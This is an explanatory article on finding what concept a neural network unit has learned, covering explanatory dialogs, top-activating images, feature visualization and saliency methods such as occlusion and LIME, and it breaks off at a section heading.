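# Explanatory dialogs for finding what concept a neural network unit has learned

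## What is an explanatory dialog about a network unit?

An explanatory dialog is a series of questions and answers about a machine-learning model in which each question can depend on earlier answers. One use is to find out what a unit, a single small part of a neural network, responds to. A network that sorts photographs into classes has thousands of units, arranged in layers. Training adjusts them all together until the network classifies well, and nobody assigns a meaning to any of them. Researchers still find units that respond to table lamps, bicycle wheels or people. In a dialog, the user looks at some evidence, guesses what the unit detects, and chooses the next question to test that guess. A static explanation, such as a caption, label or heat map, doesn't let the user ask follow-up questions.

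### Units, activations and concepts

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any part of a network that yields one number, called its activation, for each input. A unit can be a single neuron, a channel of a convolutional network, a weighted combination of neurons, the output for one class, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a larger set of components, few of them active at once). Larger components, such as the attention heads of a language model, are not units under this definition because their output is not a single number.

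A convolutional channel needs one extra step to fit, since it produces a whole grid of numbers. Take a toy image of four by four pixels, dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, and a channel with a filter of two by two weights:

$$
x=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
w=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
A(x)=\begin{pmatrix}0&2&0\\0&2&0\\0&2&0\end{pmatrix}
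$$

The channel slides the filter over the image. At each position it multiplies the four weights by the four pixels beneath them and adds up the products. The result is the activation map $A(x)$, which is high exactly where dark meets bright. To get one number, take the largest value in the map, here 2. (The average, 2/3, would also do, but the choice matters: an image with one sharp edge in a corner can beat an image full of faint edges on the maximum and lose to it on the average.)

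This channel is better described as a detector of vertical edges with the bright side on the right than as a detector of vertical edges in general. If the image is mirrored so that the bright side is on the left, the middle column of the map becomes −2. Most networks replace negative values with zero, so the activation drops to 0. One changed image is enough to show that the first description that comes to mind is too broad, even for a unit with only four weights.

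A person could tell what the four-weight filter detects by looking at its weights. This doesn't work deeper in a network, where a channel takes the maps of the channels below it as input, so its weights no longer correspond to anything visible. The fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 256 such channels. The practical approach is to experiment by feeding in images, watching a channel's activation, and looking for a concept that fits.

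A concept here is a property that people can name or point to. Been Kim, a researcher at Google, explained the preference for concepts to Quanta Magazine (2019) by noting that a person describing a photograph mentions a dog with puffy hair, not the colour values of pixels 100 to 200. The same part of an image can show concepts at several levels. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled images labelled for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, and a single pixel can carry the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". A unit that fires on that pixel might be responding to any of the three. For one channel in AlexNet's fourth layer, their automatic method chose the label "crosswalk" where a human annotator had written "horizontal lines". Both labels fit the images, but only "horizontal lines" would suggest that the channel also responds to a window blind.

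Some units respond to several unrelated concepts and are called polysemantic. Bau and colleagues noted that a unit could pass their test for more than one concept, but they counted only the best match for each unit. A polysemantic unit can be hard to distinguish from one that has learned a single broad concept. Oikarinen and colleagues describe a neuron that activates on dogs and cats but not on bears, monkeys or flamingos. "Dog" is too narrow a description and "animal" is too broad, but "pet" fits exactly, so the neuron is not polysemantic. A neuron that activated on dogs and bicycle wheels would be polysemantic, because no single word covers both.

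Individual channels in AlexNet's fifth layer match human concepts far more often than random mixtures of them do. Bau and colleagues tested this in a version trained to recognise places, by replacing the layer's 256 channels with random mixtures of the same channels. This rotation loses no information, and the rest of the network can undo it, but the number of distinct concepts that matched some unit fell by 80 percent. Not every channel matches a concept, though. Human raters agreed with an earlier set of human interpretations for 194 of the 256 channels, and for only 57 of the 96 in the first layer, so a dialog about a random unit may end without a name for it. *ConceptTracer* (2026) still lists the interpretability of individual neurons among the field's central questions, and describes Neuronpedia, which deals mainly with sparse-autoencoder features, as the only known application for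 exploring such representations interactively.

### Why a single explanation falls short

The case for dialog comes from two 2018 papers about classifiers. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) says that people want an explanation to be both easy to understand and faithful, meaning that it conveys the true cause of the output, and that these two goals conflict. A complete trace of one prediction through a network with millions of nodes would be faithful, but no one could understand it. Any simplification leaves something out, and the reader cannot see what is missing. Weld had made the same point in *Explainable AI: a discussion with Dan Weld* (Davey, 2017), where he said that every explanation rests on simplifying assumptions and that no one simplification will suit all audiences, because they want different amounts of detail.

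Bansal (2018), in *Explanatory Dialogs*, a short research proposal, adds two complaints about the tools of the time. Methods that approximate a model's behaviour around one input can be badly wrong about inputs elsewhere. And none of the tools let users do anything with what they had just learned. His remedy has three parts:

- The system starts with a simple explanation and says openly that it is an approximation.
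- The user drills down where the simple version seems doubtful, for instance by asking for smaller image regions, for the training examples behind a decision, or for an explanation in terms the user supplies.
- The user acts on the result, by changing an input, adding training data, fixing a wrong label or imposing a constraint.

This scheme is attractive because it does not have to solve the trade-off between simplicity and fidelity. Each answer stays simple enough to follow, and the answers together provide fidelity where the user needs it. Weld and Bansal would let users drill down "until they are satisfied with their understanding".

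A user's satisfaction is a poor sign that the guess is right, so a dialog with that stopping rule also needs some independent check. Weld and Bansal cite evidence for this in their own survey. The psychologist Derek Koehler found that merely presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim more likely. Tania Lombrozo found that people prefer an explanation with one clause to a conjunction, even when the conjunction is more probable. A user studying a unit that responds only to fur and stripes together might therefore be satisfied with "fur".

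Weld and Bansal draw on the social sciences to argue that explanation should be a conversation. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another. One of his main conclusions is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people usually ask why P (the fact) happened instead of Q (the foil). He illustrates this with an imaginary system that classifies arthropods. Asked why an image shows a spider and not a beetle, the system cites the eight legs, since beetles have six. It would be true but unhelpful to say that the animal has no stinger, because beetles have none either. That would be a good answer if the user had asked about a bee. Weld and Bansal give a similar example with an indigo bunting. Its blue colour distinguishes it from a chickadee, but a user who wonders why the classifier did not see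 denim trousers needs to hear about the wings and beak. A dialog lets the user name the foil, so the system doesn't have to guess it as it would in a static explanation.

The other support comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, whose maxims of conversation Miller reviews. The relevant one here, the maxim of quantity, is to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Miller describes a study by Tetlock and Boettger that supports the second half of this maxim. Participants predicted a student's grades from the hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31, and adding irrelevant facts about the student pulled both predictions towards the middle. In a follow-up, the experimenters told participants that the facts had been picked at random from the student's history, and the effect went away. People apparently assume that whatever an explainer mentions must matter, so an explanation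 with too much detail is misleading as well as tiring. Miller also states that explanations need not be in natural language, and *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* (2017), which he wrote with colleagues, extends the maxims to visual explanations.

This evidence is about how people explain things to each other, so it supports the dialog format but does little to show whether a system's answers about a network are true. Miller also restricts his survey to everyday explanations of particular facts and mostly leaves out general relationships, which are the subject of scientific explanation.

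### The dog/fish dialog

Weld and Bansal list seven things a user should be able to do after seeing an initial explanation:

- change the foil, by asking why the classifier did not choose some other class;
- ask for more detail, perhaps for only some of the inputs (their example is a user who cares only about women over fifty);
- ask for the rationale, which the system can answer by showing the training examples that most influenced the decision;
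- ask about sensitivity: what is the smallest change to certain features that would alter the output?
- change the vocabulary, by adding or removing a feature in which the system phrases its explanation;
- alter the input and look at both the new prediction and the new explanation;
- adjust the model itself, for instance with new training examples or corrected labels.

The sensitivity question was added after the March 2018 version, Weld and Bansal's *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence*, which has only the other six. Both versions and Bansal's proposal then work through the same example, a classifier that distinguishes dogs from fish and is built on Inception v3, a standard image network.

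The photograph shows a clownfish among sea anemones, and the classifier correctly outputs "fish". So far, the user has no reason to doubt that the fish led to this output.

The user asks why. The system answers with LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around this one image and scores superpixels (patches of neighbouring, similar pixels). Green superpixels count towards "fish" and red ones towards "dog", but the anemones in the background are green and the fish itself is red. This sharply changes the user's belief about the classifier, which seems to have learned to recognise anemones and got the right answer for a bad reason.

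Next the user asks why the green regions help, and the system shows the training images that most affected this prediction. It finds them with influence functions, which estimate how much a given training example affected a given output. The images contain both anemones and clownfish. They are consistent with the user's suspicion about anemones, but clownfish could also be the explanation, and the user can't tell from these images which is right because the two appear together in them.

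To tell them apart, the user edits the anemones out of the photograph and submits it again. The classifier still outputs "fish", and in the new explanation the superpixels that support "fish" are on the animal. The user can now stop believing that the classifier needs anemones. Bansal concludes that without the second explanation, the user might have been left with an incomplete understanding of the system.

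The superpixels in the first answer may have fairly shown how the classifier handled that particular photograph. The mistake was to infer from "the anemones carried the decision here" that "the fish would not have been enough". Miller's survey uses the term "multiple sufficient causes" for cases like this, where either of two things can bring about the outcome and the presence of one hides that the other would have been enough. Removing one of them from the image is a much better way to detect this than mapping a single unedited image.

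The dialog also covers only one photograph, and it ends before anyone removes the fish and leaves the anemones. That edit would show whether anemones alone make the classifier predict "fish". If they do, the classifier has a real flaw that the user has just dismissed.

The example is only an illustration from a position paper, and Weld and Bansal call it a possible dialog. They wrote the questions in English for readability and say a graphical interface would probably work better. Bansal had written preliminary code for two of the moves, switching to another representation and editing the image. He left the question of how dialogs affect users' performance to later research, and user studies have since examined it.

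### From a classifier's decision to a hidden unit

In both papers, the questions are about a classifier's decision on a given input. Someone who wants to know what a unit has learned is instead asking which possible input images raise the unit's activation, and what those images have in common. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the goal as a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation, one that covers inputs with low activation as well as high.

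Much of the dialog about a classifier also applies to a network unit, because a class output is itself a unit. The dog/fish classifier computes a single "fish" score for each image, and every step of the dialog can be restated as a question about what raises or lowers that score. The same steps apply to a channel in the middle of the network, with "activation" in place of "prediction". Weld and Bansal propose that a user understands a model to the degree that they can predict how a change to the input will change the output. This standard applies to channels too, so someone who claims that a channel detects striped fur should be able to predict what will happen to its activation if the stripes are removed.

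Unlike an output, a hidden unit has no label stating what it is supposed to respond to. The green anemones were alarming only because the output that responded to them was labeled "fish". If a hidden unit responds to anemones, nothing has gone wrong, and the user has found an anemone detector. *Network Dissection* used images in which people had labeled the concepts, but someone still has to work out which of those concepts, if any, belongs to which unit. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes this task as roughly the inverse of machine learning, because it searches for the concept that matches a fixed network, whereas training searches for a network that matches a fixed concept. The user of a dialog has to supply the candidate concepts, and the right one may not be on any existing list.

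Without a class label, the foil has to be another image rather than another class, so the user asks why one photograph activates the unit when a similar one does not. The dialog also needs a different starting point. Weld and Bansal begin with one photograph because they are explaining one decision, but a hidden unit has no such decision, and a photograph picked at random would usually produce an activation near zero. It makes more sense to begin by searching a dataset for images that activate the unit strongly. Miller's account is also restricted to explanations of particular facts, whereas a unit's concept is a general relationship. Contrast and brevity probably help with general claims too, but a general claim, like a scientific hypothesis, needs testing on many cases, so one exchange that ends in agreement is not enough. Automatic methods have the same difficulty. According to *Select,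 Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), existing methods that attach a description to a neuron cannot determine whether the neuron truly encodes the concept described.

A dialog about a unit, adapted in this way, uses four kinds of questions. Suppose the unit is a channel deep in an image classifier.

1. Which images activate it most? The system returns the top-activating examples from a dataset. Say that they are tigers, zebras and tabby cats, so that the user suspects striped fur.
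2. Which part of the image matters? A saliency map marks how much each region contributes to the activation. If the grass around the tiger lights up and its flank does not, the guess is in trouble.
3. What happens when the image changes? The user makes a counterfactual image, such as the same tiger with a plain coat, and compares the two activations.
4. Does the suspected concept survive closer tests? These are the drill-down questions, and they try narrower and broader versions of the guess. A striped shirt has the stripes without the fur, and a lion has the fur without the stripes. If the shirt activates the unit as strongly as the tiger did, "striped fur" was too narrow, and the user has to go back to the images with a different idea.

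## What do a unit's top-activating images show?

To find a unit's top-activating examples, the system runs every image in a dataset through the network and shows the user the $k$ images with the highest activation. For a convolutional channel, it ranks images by a single score, usually the maximum or mean of the activation map. Changing the score, $k$ or the dataset can change what the images seem to have in common.

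### Score, number and dataset

Suppose the channel whose top images are tigers, zebras and tabby cats has a map of 14 by 14 positions. In one photograph, a distant zebra covers four positions, each with an activation of 9. In another, a tabby cat fills half the map with an activation of 4. Ranking the images by maximum activation puts the zebra first, by 9 to 4, while ranking them by mean activation puts the cat first, by 2 to 0.18. A user who sees only the list sorted by maximum may get small animals in wide landscapes and wonder whether the channel detects grassland.

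Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, describe the maximum as a measure of peak strength, which a small but strongly activating detail can dominate, and the mean as a measure of how much of the feature is present. They suggest adding the standard deviation to the mean, because the mean can't distinguish one strong spot from weak activation everywhere. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) trains one axis of a network to line up with the concept "bed". In an early layer, the top ten images for that axis shared warm colours when ranked by the mean and boundaries between colours when ranked by the maximum. The same two scores apply to ordinary units, which have no such training. *DUNE* (2026) ranks single positions in the maps instead of reducing each map to one score, so the list consists of image regions and the user doesn't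 have to search a whole photograph for the relevant part.

Adding more images from the very top of a unit's ranking may help little, but a very short list can hide variety. *Circuit Insights* (2025), which is about language models, mentions earlier work in which going beyond five to ten top examples brought little improvement. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a unit whose top 15 images include turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, and suggests "something underwater" as its concept. If only three images had been shown, they might all have been turtles. Twenty is a common number in recent work. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), a vision-language model is shown a unit's top 20 out of 50,000 generated images, with heatmaps, and judges whether one concept explains all 20, so a "yes" covers only 0.04 percent of the images.

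The dataset sets a harder limit, since the search can't return what isn't in it. A detector of horizontal lines will look like a crosswalk detector if all the photographs show streets. The clearest demonstration comes from text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched several datasets for the sentences that most activated the same neuron, number 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and reported a historical event, and those from a collection of novels described characters pulling out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

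To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues gave annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. This suggests the patterns were mostly real, but each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different ones across four datasets. Random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of neurons, produced patterns about as often as single neurons did (27 of 33 sets). A clear pattern in a neuron's top examples is therefore weak evidence that training gave the neuron a particular role.

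Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect to three causes:

- The datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the far end of any direction holds different sentences in each.
- BERT places similar sentences close together, so whatever lies at the far end tends to share a topic.
- Annotators differ in how readily they see patterns. One found 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

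A few odd inputs also appear in many units' lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1 percent of the Quora sentences filled 48 percent of all top-ten places. The illusion persisted without these outliers, but it's still worth checking whether an image that tops one unit's list also tops many others.

Bolukbasi and colleagues left open whether image networks behave the same way. The rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues suggests that they differ in one respect, since random mixtures of AlexNet's channels matched far fewer concepts than the channels themselves. The experiment doesn't show whether a channel's top images would suggest the same concept on a second dataset. A user can check this by repeating the search on another dataset and comparing both the images and the activations. If the best images in the second dataset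 barely activate the unit, their common theme probably means little. In BERT, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped for 38 percent of dataset pairs, so in many cases neither list could be dismissed for having weak activations.

More recent work finds that even a second sample from the same dataset can make a large difference. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied sparse-autoencoder features in two language models. In the usual procedure, one language model describes a feature from examples and another scores how well the description predicts the feature's activations. The team changed the text corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the describing model and the wording of the description, one at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation,

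$$
\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}
$$

which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features. It is near 1 if each feature keeps its score when the conditions change, and near 0 if the score depends almost entirely on the conditions. On the smaller model, rewording the descriptions left it at 0.86 for a score based on predicting the activation of each token and 0.82 for one based on picking out the activating passages. Redrawing the examples brought these down to −0.02 and 0.18. The ten best-scoring features in one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best in another.

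This result means that a description that fits one small sample may fit the next one badly. Each new draw doesn't necessarily suggest a new concept, though, because these are scores of descriptions, and the descriptions stayed similar by automatic measures. Changing the corpus had a similar effect, even between two collections of general web text, where the features probably weren't specialized for either one.

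### Photographs and synthetic images

More photographs don't always help, because visual features rarely occur alone. The top images for a unit that detects feathers will mostly show birds, so they will also contain beaks, claws and blue sky. Feature visualization is supposed to avoid this by making an image from scratch. It starts with random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, adjusts the pixels to raise it, and repeats the calculation and adjustment thousands of times. Without further constraints, the result tends to look like noise, so researchers add terms to the objective that favour natural-looking images. Sometimes they also add a term that makes several images for one unit differ from each other.

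*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how much top-activating images help people predict a unit's response. The units were channels from Inception V1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each trial, participants saw two new photographs and had to pick which one activated the channel very strongly; the other activated it very weakly. In one condition, they could also see nine reference photographs with very high activation and nine with very low activation. In a second condition, the reference images were feature visualizations instead, and in a third there were none.

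The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82 ± 4 percent of the time with feature visualizations (chance was 50 percent). With photographs, which the team had meant as a simple baseline, they were right 92 ± 2 percent of the time and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. Without references, they were close to chance. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage of photographs and found no significant difference between experts and lay people. In that experiment, accuracy rose from 73 percent with one strongly activating photograph to 91 percent with nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues' *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) also found that feature visualizations had no substantial advantage over photographs, this time for predicting the effect of covering part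 of an image.

The 92 percent measures how often participants chose correctly when asked which photograph looked more like the references, not the share of channels they understood. Participants never had to name a concept. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised that people could do the task. They also deliberately made it as easy as possible by taking the test photographs from the two extremes of the activation range.

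Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same task to test whether larger or better-trained networks have more interpretable units. They compared nine models, from GoogLeNet (Inception V1) with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million, including some trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. With photographs as references, people were right about 80 percent of the time for all the models. No model did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and the newest designs did slightly worse. Units within one model differed considerably, so a user can't tell from the choice of network whether a given unit will be easy to interpret.

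Feature visualizations may also be a poor guide to how a unit responds to photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a small circuit that uses a classifier to tell photographs from synthetic images and changes what a unit responds to accordingly. The unit responds to feathers in photographs and to donuts in synthetic images, so its feature visualization shows a donut. When they did this to the whole last layer of Inception V1, they could make the visualizations show anything they liked, even the Mona Lisa, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

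Few users will face a network rigged in this way, but Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary Inception V1. In each layer, they compared the activations caused by photographs of a class with those caused by the feature visualization for that class. Through the first two thirds of the network, the visualization for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of other things as to photographs of cats. The similarity rose only in the last third.

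Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what the extremes of a function can reveal. Suppose a user knows the inputs that give a unit its lowest and highest activations, and that these activations are 0 and 10. If the user guesses 5 for every other input, the guess is never off by more than 5. No other rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because for any unit there is another with the same two extremes and very different behaviour in between. The theorem is about worst cases, so feature visualizations may still often be informative. Much the same reasoning applies to photographs, though, since a list of nine top images fixes the unit's activation for only nine inputs. They advise using feature visualizations to explore rather than to confirm, and combining them with images from a dataset.

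A user who asks for synthetic images should ask for several. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the technique to a model of brain responses, targeting a region known to respond to faces. Different starting points gave different images, and the one with the highest activation did not look the most like a face. The paper recommends choosing by eye from several runs. This works when the answer is known in advance, but with an unknown unit the user could pick whichever image fits their current guess.

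### Below the top of the range

In the most worrying result from the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, accuracy dropped sharply when the test photographs were slightly less extreme. For two of the models, they kept the reference photographs the same but took the test photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation. The drop was already sharp at the 99th percentile, and with feature visualizations accuracy fell almost to chance. Units that were easy to judge with the most extreme photographs were not necessarily easy with these. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99 percent of the dataset does, although in a dataset of a million images, 10,000 would rank above it.

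One possible explanation is that the top images form a separate group with a concept of their own. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, which makes this less likely. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method that labels units automatically, had a similar problem. Its descriptions fitted random images from the top 0.1 percent quite well, but images from the top 1 and 5 percent began to show quite different concepts. This may be partly because the dataset had too few images of each concept to fill the wider range.

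A user can therefore learn a lot by asking for images that activate a unit moderately. If the channel for striped fur gives zebras 9, tabby cats 6 and plain brown dogs 5, then stripes probably add to a more general response to fur. The top nine images would have shown only the stripes. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a classifier whose known bias was invisible in the top images for an output unit but appeared in the middle of the range. Mislabelled and atypical images also collect in the middle, so it takes more effort to interpret.

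Near misses are images that resemble the top ones but barely activate the unit. They narrow the guess because whatever they share with the top images can't be enough on its own to activate the unit strongly. If the top images show tigers and a leopard scores close to zero, "big cat" is probably wrong. Random low-activation images are less useful, since a photograph of a teapot is compatible with nearly every guess about tigers. Even so, the extreme negative examples in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues improved performance, and three participants said they had relied on them. The choice of cut-offs is a matter of judgment. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) tried several and settled on at least 80 percent of the unit's maximum for positive examples and at most 20 percent for negative ones.

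The third request is for a more varied sample. A baseline in *Circuit Insights* stores a feature's 1,000 highest activations and draws 15 of them at random, so that near-duplicates at the very top don't fill the list. Sampling from the whole dataset adds too much variety, because most images barely activate a selective unit. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared descriptions based on five of the top 20 samples with descriptions based on five random samples. Those based on top samples scored higher, at 0.160 versus 0.140 for visual neurons and 0.240 versus 0.149 for text neurons. However, the descriptions were tested on other samples from the same top 20, so a description could be wrong about lower activations without scoring worse.

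*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticizes evaluations in which people rate how well a description matches a unit's top images. Such ratings measure only recall, the share of strongly activating images that the description covers. "Animal" would get full marks for a unit that responds only to striped fur, because its top images, such as tigers and zebras, all show animals. The paper proposes measuring the correlation between description and activation across all inputs instead.

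Before reading anything into the top images, it also makes sense to check that they stand out. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* divides the 99th percentile of a unit's activations by the median and sets aside units for which this ratio is low. If the 99th percentile is 10 and the median is 1, the top images have something that most images lack. If the two are 1.3 and 1, the ranking may be little more than noise, although people would probably still find a theme in it. (The ratio is undefined for a unit that is silent on more than half of the images, and such a unit may be very selective.)

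### From images to candidate concepts

Even when a unit passes this check, its top images can be misleading. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, the top images for neuron 162 of a small image classifier suggested two concepts, "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". When the researchers generated new images of each concept, the activation rate was 0.98 for the coats and 0.26 for the beards. Both concepts were reasonable interpretations of the top images, and presumably many of the animals with curly coats also had beards.

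After this first question, it is therefore sensible to list several candidate concepts, including some that the user finds unlikely. For the unit with the turtles, divers, whales and sharks, the list might contain "something underwater", "blue background", "large rounded body" and "several unrelated things". Grouping the images by appearance can help with the last of these. Each candidate leads to a different prediction. If the unit responds to blue backgrounds, a kite in a clear sky should activate it, and if it responds to rounded bodies, a whale on a beach should. The dataset may contain neither photograph, and another twenty pictures of sea animals in blue water would not rule out any of the four candidates.

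## What does a saliency map of a unit add?

A saliency map can help rule out some of these candidates without any new photographs. If it marks the water around a diver but not the diver, "large rounded body" becomes unlikely. "Blue background" also becomes unlikely if the map marks the diver in one photograph and a whale in another.

Most saliency tools explain a classifier's label, as the heat map in the dog/fish dialog did. A map for the label "scuba diver" might mark the mask and air tank, because they raise that class's score. For a hidden channel that responds to blue water, the map of the same photograph should mark the water. To get that map, the user has to set the tool to explain the unit's activation on image $x$, written $a(x)$ below, instead of the class score.

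### Four ways to make the map

For a convolutional channel, the saliency map that takes the least computation is the channel's own activation map, a grid of, say, 14 by 14 cells. The system enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph by interpolating between the cells, then keeps the pixels above a cut-off. This takes only one run of the network. If the cut-off is half the highest activation in each photograph, nearly every photograph gets a highlighted region, even one that hardly activates the unit. A single cut-off for the whole dataset leaves such photographs blank.

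This method assumes that a cell's activation comes from the pixels directly beneath it. In a deep layer, each cell depends on a much wider area of the image, so a cell over the sky may be active because of a dog's ear nearby. The grid also limits the detail. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) notes that each cell of a 14 by 14 grid corresponds to 16 by 16 pixels, so its maps of hands can't resolve the edges of single fingers. A class output has no grid of its own, so Grad-CAM, a popular method for class scores, builds one by adding up the activation maps of a late layer, each weighted by how strongly the score depends on it.

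The gradient gives a finer map. It measures how much the activation would change if one pixel changed slightly:

$$
M(x)=\left|\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}\right|
$$

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) is an early source of such maps, for class scores. The four-weight edge detector from the beginning shows what they look like. With the mean of the activation map as the score, and negative values set to zero, the gradient on the image that is dark on the left and bright on the right is

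$$
\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}=\frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&1&0\\0&-2&2&0\\0&-2&2&0\\0&-1&1&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

Only the pixels on either side of the edge affect the unit's activation. Brightening a pixel on the dark side lowers it, and brightening one on the bright side raises it. Many tools take the absolute values of these effects, so the user can't tell which side has to be bright.

Computing a gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The map shows the effect of tiny changes to the image, which is a poor guide to the effect of large ones when the activation has levelled off. For example, a unit may depend heavily on a tiger's stripes but barely react if they become slightly fainter. The gradient is also zero everywhere when the unit's output is zero, as the edge detector's is on the mirrored image. The map then can't show why a near miss failed to activate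 the unit, unless the user computes the gradient of the unit's value before the network sets negatives to zero.

Occlusion makes large changes instead. The system covers one region at a time with a grey square, runs the network again, and records how far the activation falls. Suppose a photograph of a tiger gives the channel for striped fur an activation of 9, and the system covers each cell of a three by three grid in turn:

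$$
\text{activation}=\begin{pmatrix}9&9&8\\9&3&6\\10&8&9\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\text{drop}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\0&6&3\\-1&1&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

The activation fell most in the centre, where the tiger's flank is, and rose by 1 in the bottom left corner. Either something in that corner was suppressing the unit, or the unit responded to the edges of the grey square.

Occlusion needs only the unit's activation from inside the network, but it takes one run per position. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a 16-pixel square takes 196 runs without overlap and 729 if it moves 8 pixels at a time. Because it covers only one region at a time, occlusion can also miss what the unit responds to. If a photograph shows two zebras and either alone is enough to give the channel a maximum of 9, covering one leaves the activation at 9. The drop is 0 for both zebras, so the map is blank.

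LIME hides several regions at once. It divides the photograph into superpixels, makes $N$ copies with random sets of superpixels hidden, and records the activation for each copy. It then fits a linear model, typically a ridge regression, as Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Explainability Transfer?*. With the unit's activation in place of the class probability, the system looks for the coefficients $\beta$ that minimize

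$$
\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i\Big(a(x_i)-\beta_0-\sum_{j}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j}\beta_j^2
$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 if superpixel $j$ is visible in copy $i$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $\pi_i$ is larger for copies that resemble the original, and $\lambda$ keeps the coefficients small. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the score of superpixel $j$ on the map.

Some copies of the photograph of two zebras hide both, and the activation drops to 0. A plain least-squares fit to the four combinations (both visible, only one or the other, neither) gives each zebra a coefficient of 4.5, so LIME finds what occlusion missed. However, the fitted model predicts 11.25 for the original photograph instead of 9, because it assumes that the contributions of superpixels add up. LIME also assumes that the superpixels follow the relevant boundaries, and it often takes about a thousand runs. Its maps can be unstable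 too. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much the maps for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, changed when the images were changed slightly. LIME did worst of the eleven methods they could apply, with a score of 1.31, compared with 0.24 for a gradient averaged over noisy copies.

Occlusion and LIME both must replace the hidden pixels with something, and the choice of replacement can matter a lot. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, removed patches from breast MRI scans in the order a saliency map ranked them, and measured how fast a classifier's confidence fell. They scored each test by the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. With black patches, the best map scored 0.346 and a random order 0.355. When they instead blocked the network from attending to the patches, the best map scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512.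 The black patches probably looked so unlike a real scan that they disrupted the classifier wherever they were. The test covers a single task and a classifier that was right only 57 percent of the time, but a grey square on a photograph could easily disrupt a network in the same way.

For a convolutional channel, it makes sense to start with the enlarged activation map, because it takes almost no extra computation, and then use occlusion to check the region it highlights.

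### Where, but not what

Suppose all four methods mark the same region, a dog's ear that sticks up against the sky. The user has learned that the collar, the grass and the owner's hand probably don't matter. But the region fits "ear", "triangle", "brown fur" and "edge against sky". A sharper map would not separate "ear" from "triangle", because both occupy the same pixels. A bright outline would be only weak evidence for "edge against sky" over "brown fur", because gradient maps tend to follow outlines anyway.

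Saliency maps of several top-activating images narrow down the candidate concepts. If the maps highlight ears on dogs and gables on houses, "triangle" becomes more plausible and "brown fur" less so. If they also highlight the ears of floppy-eared dogs, "triangle" becomes less plausible.

A clear map can also hide that a unit is polysemantic. *Locality Guided Neural Networks for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) warns that these maps depend on particular images from the dataset and might show only part of what a neuron responds to. For example, a channel that responds to both dogs' ears and bicycle wheels would produce a clear map of an ear on every photograph of a dog.

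### Does the map depend on the network?

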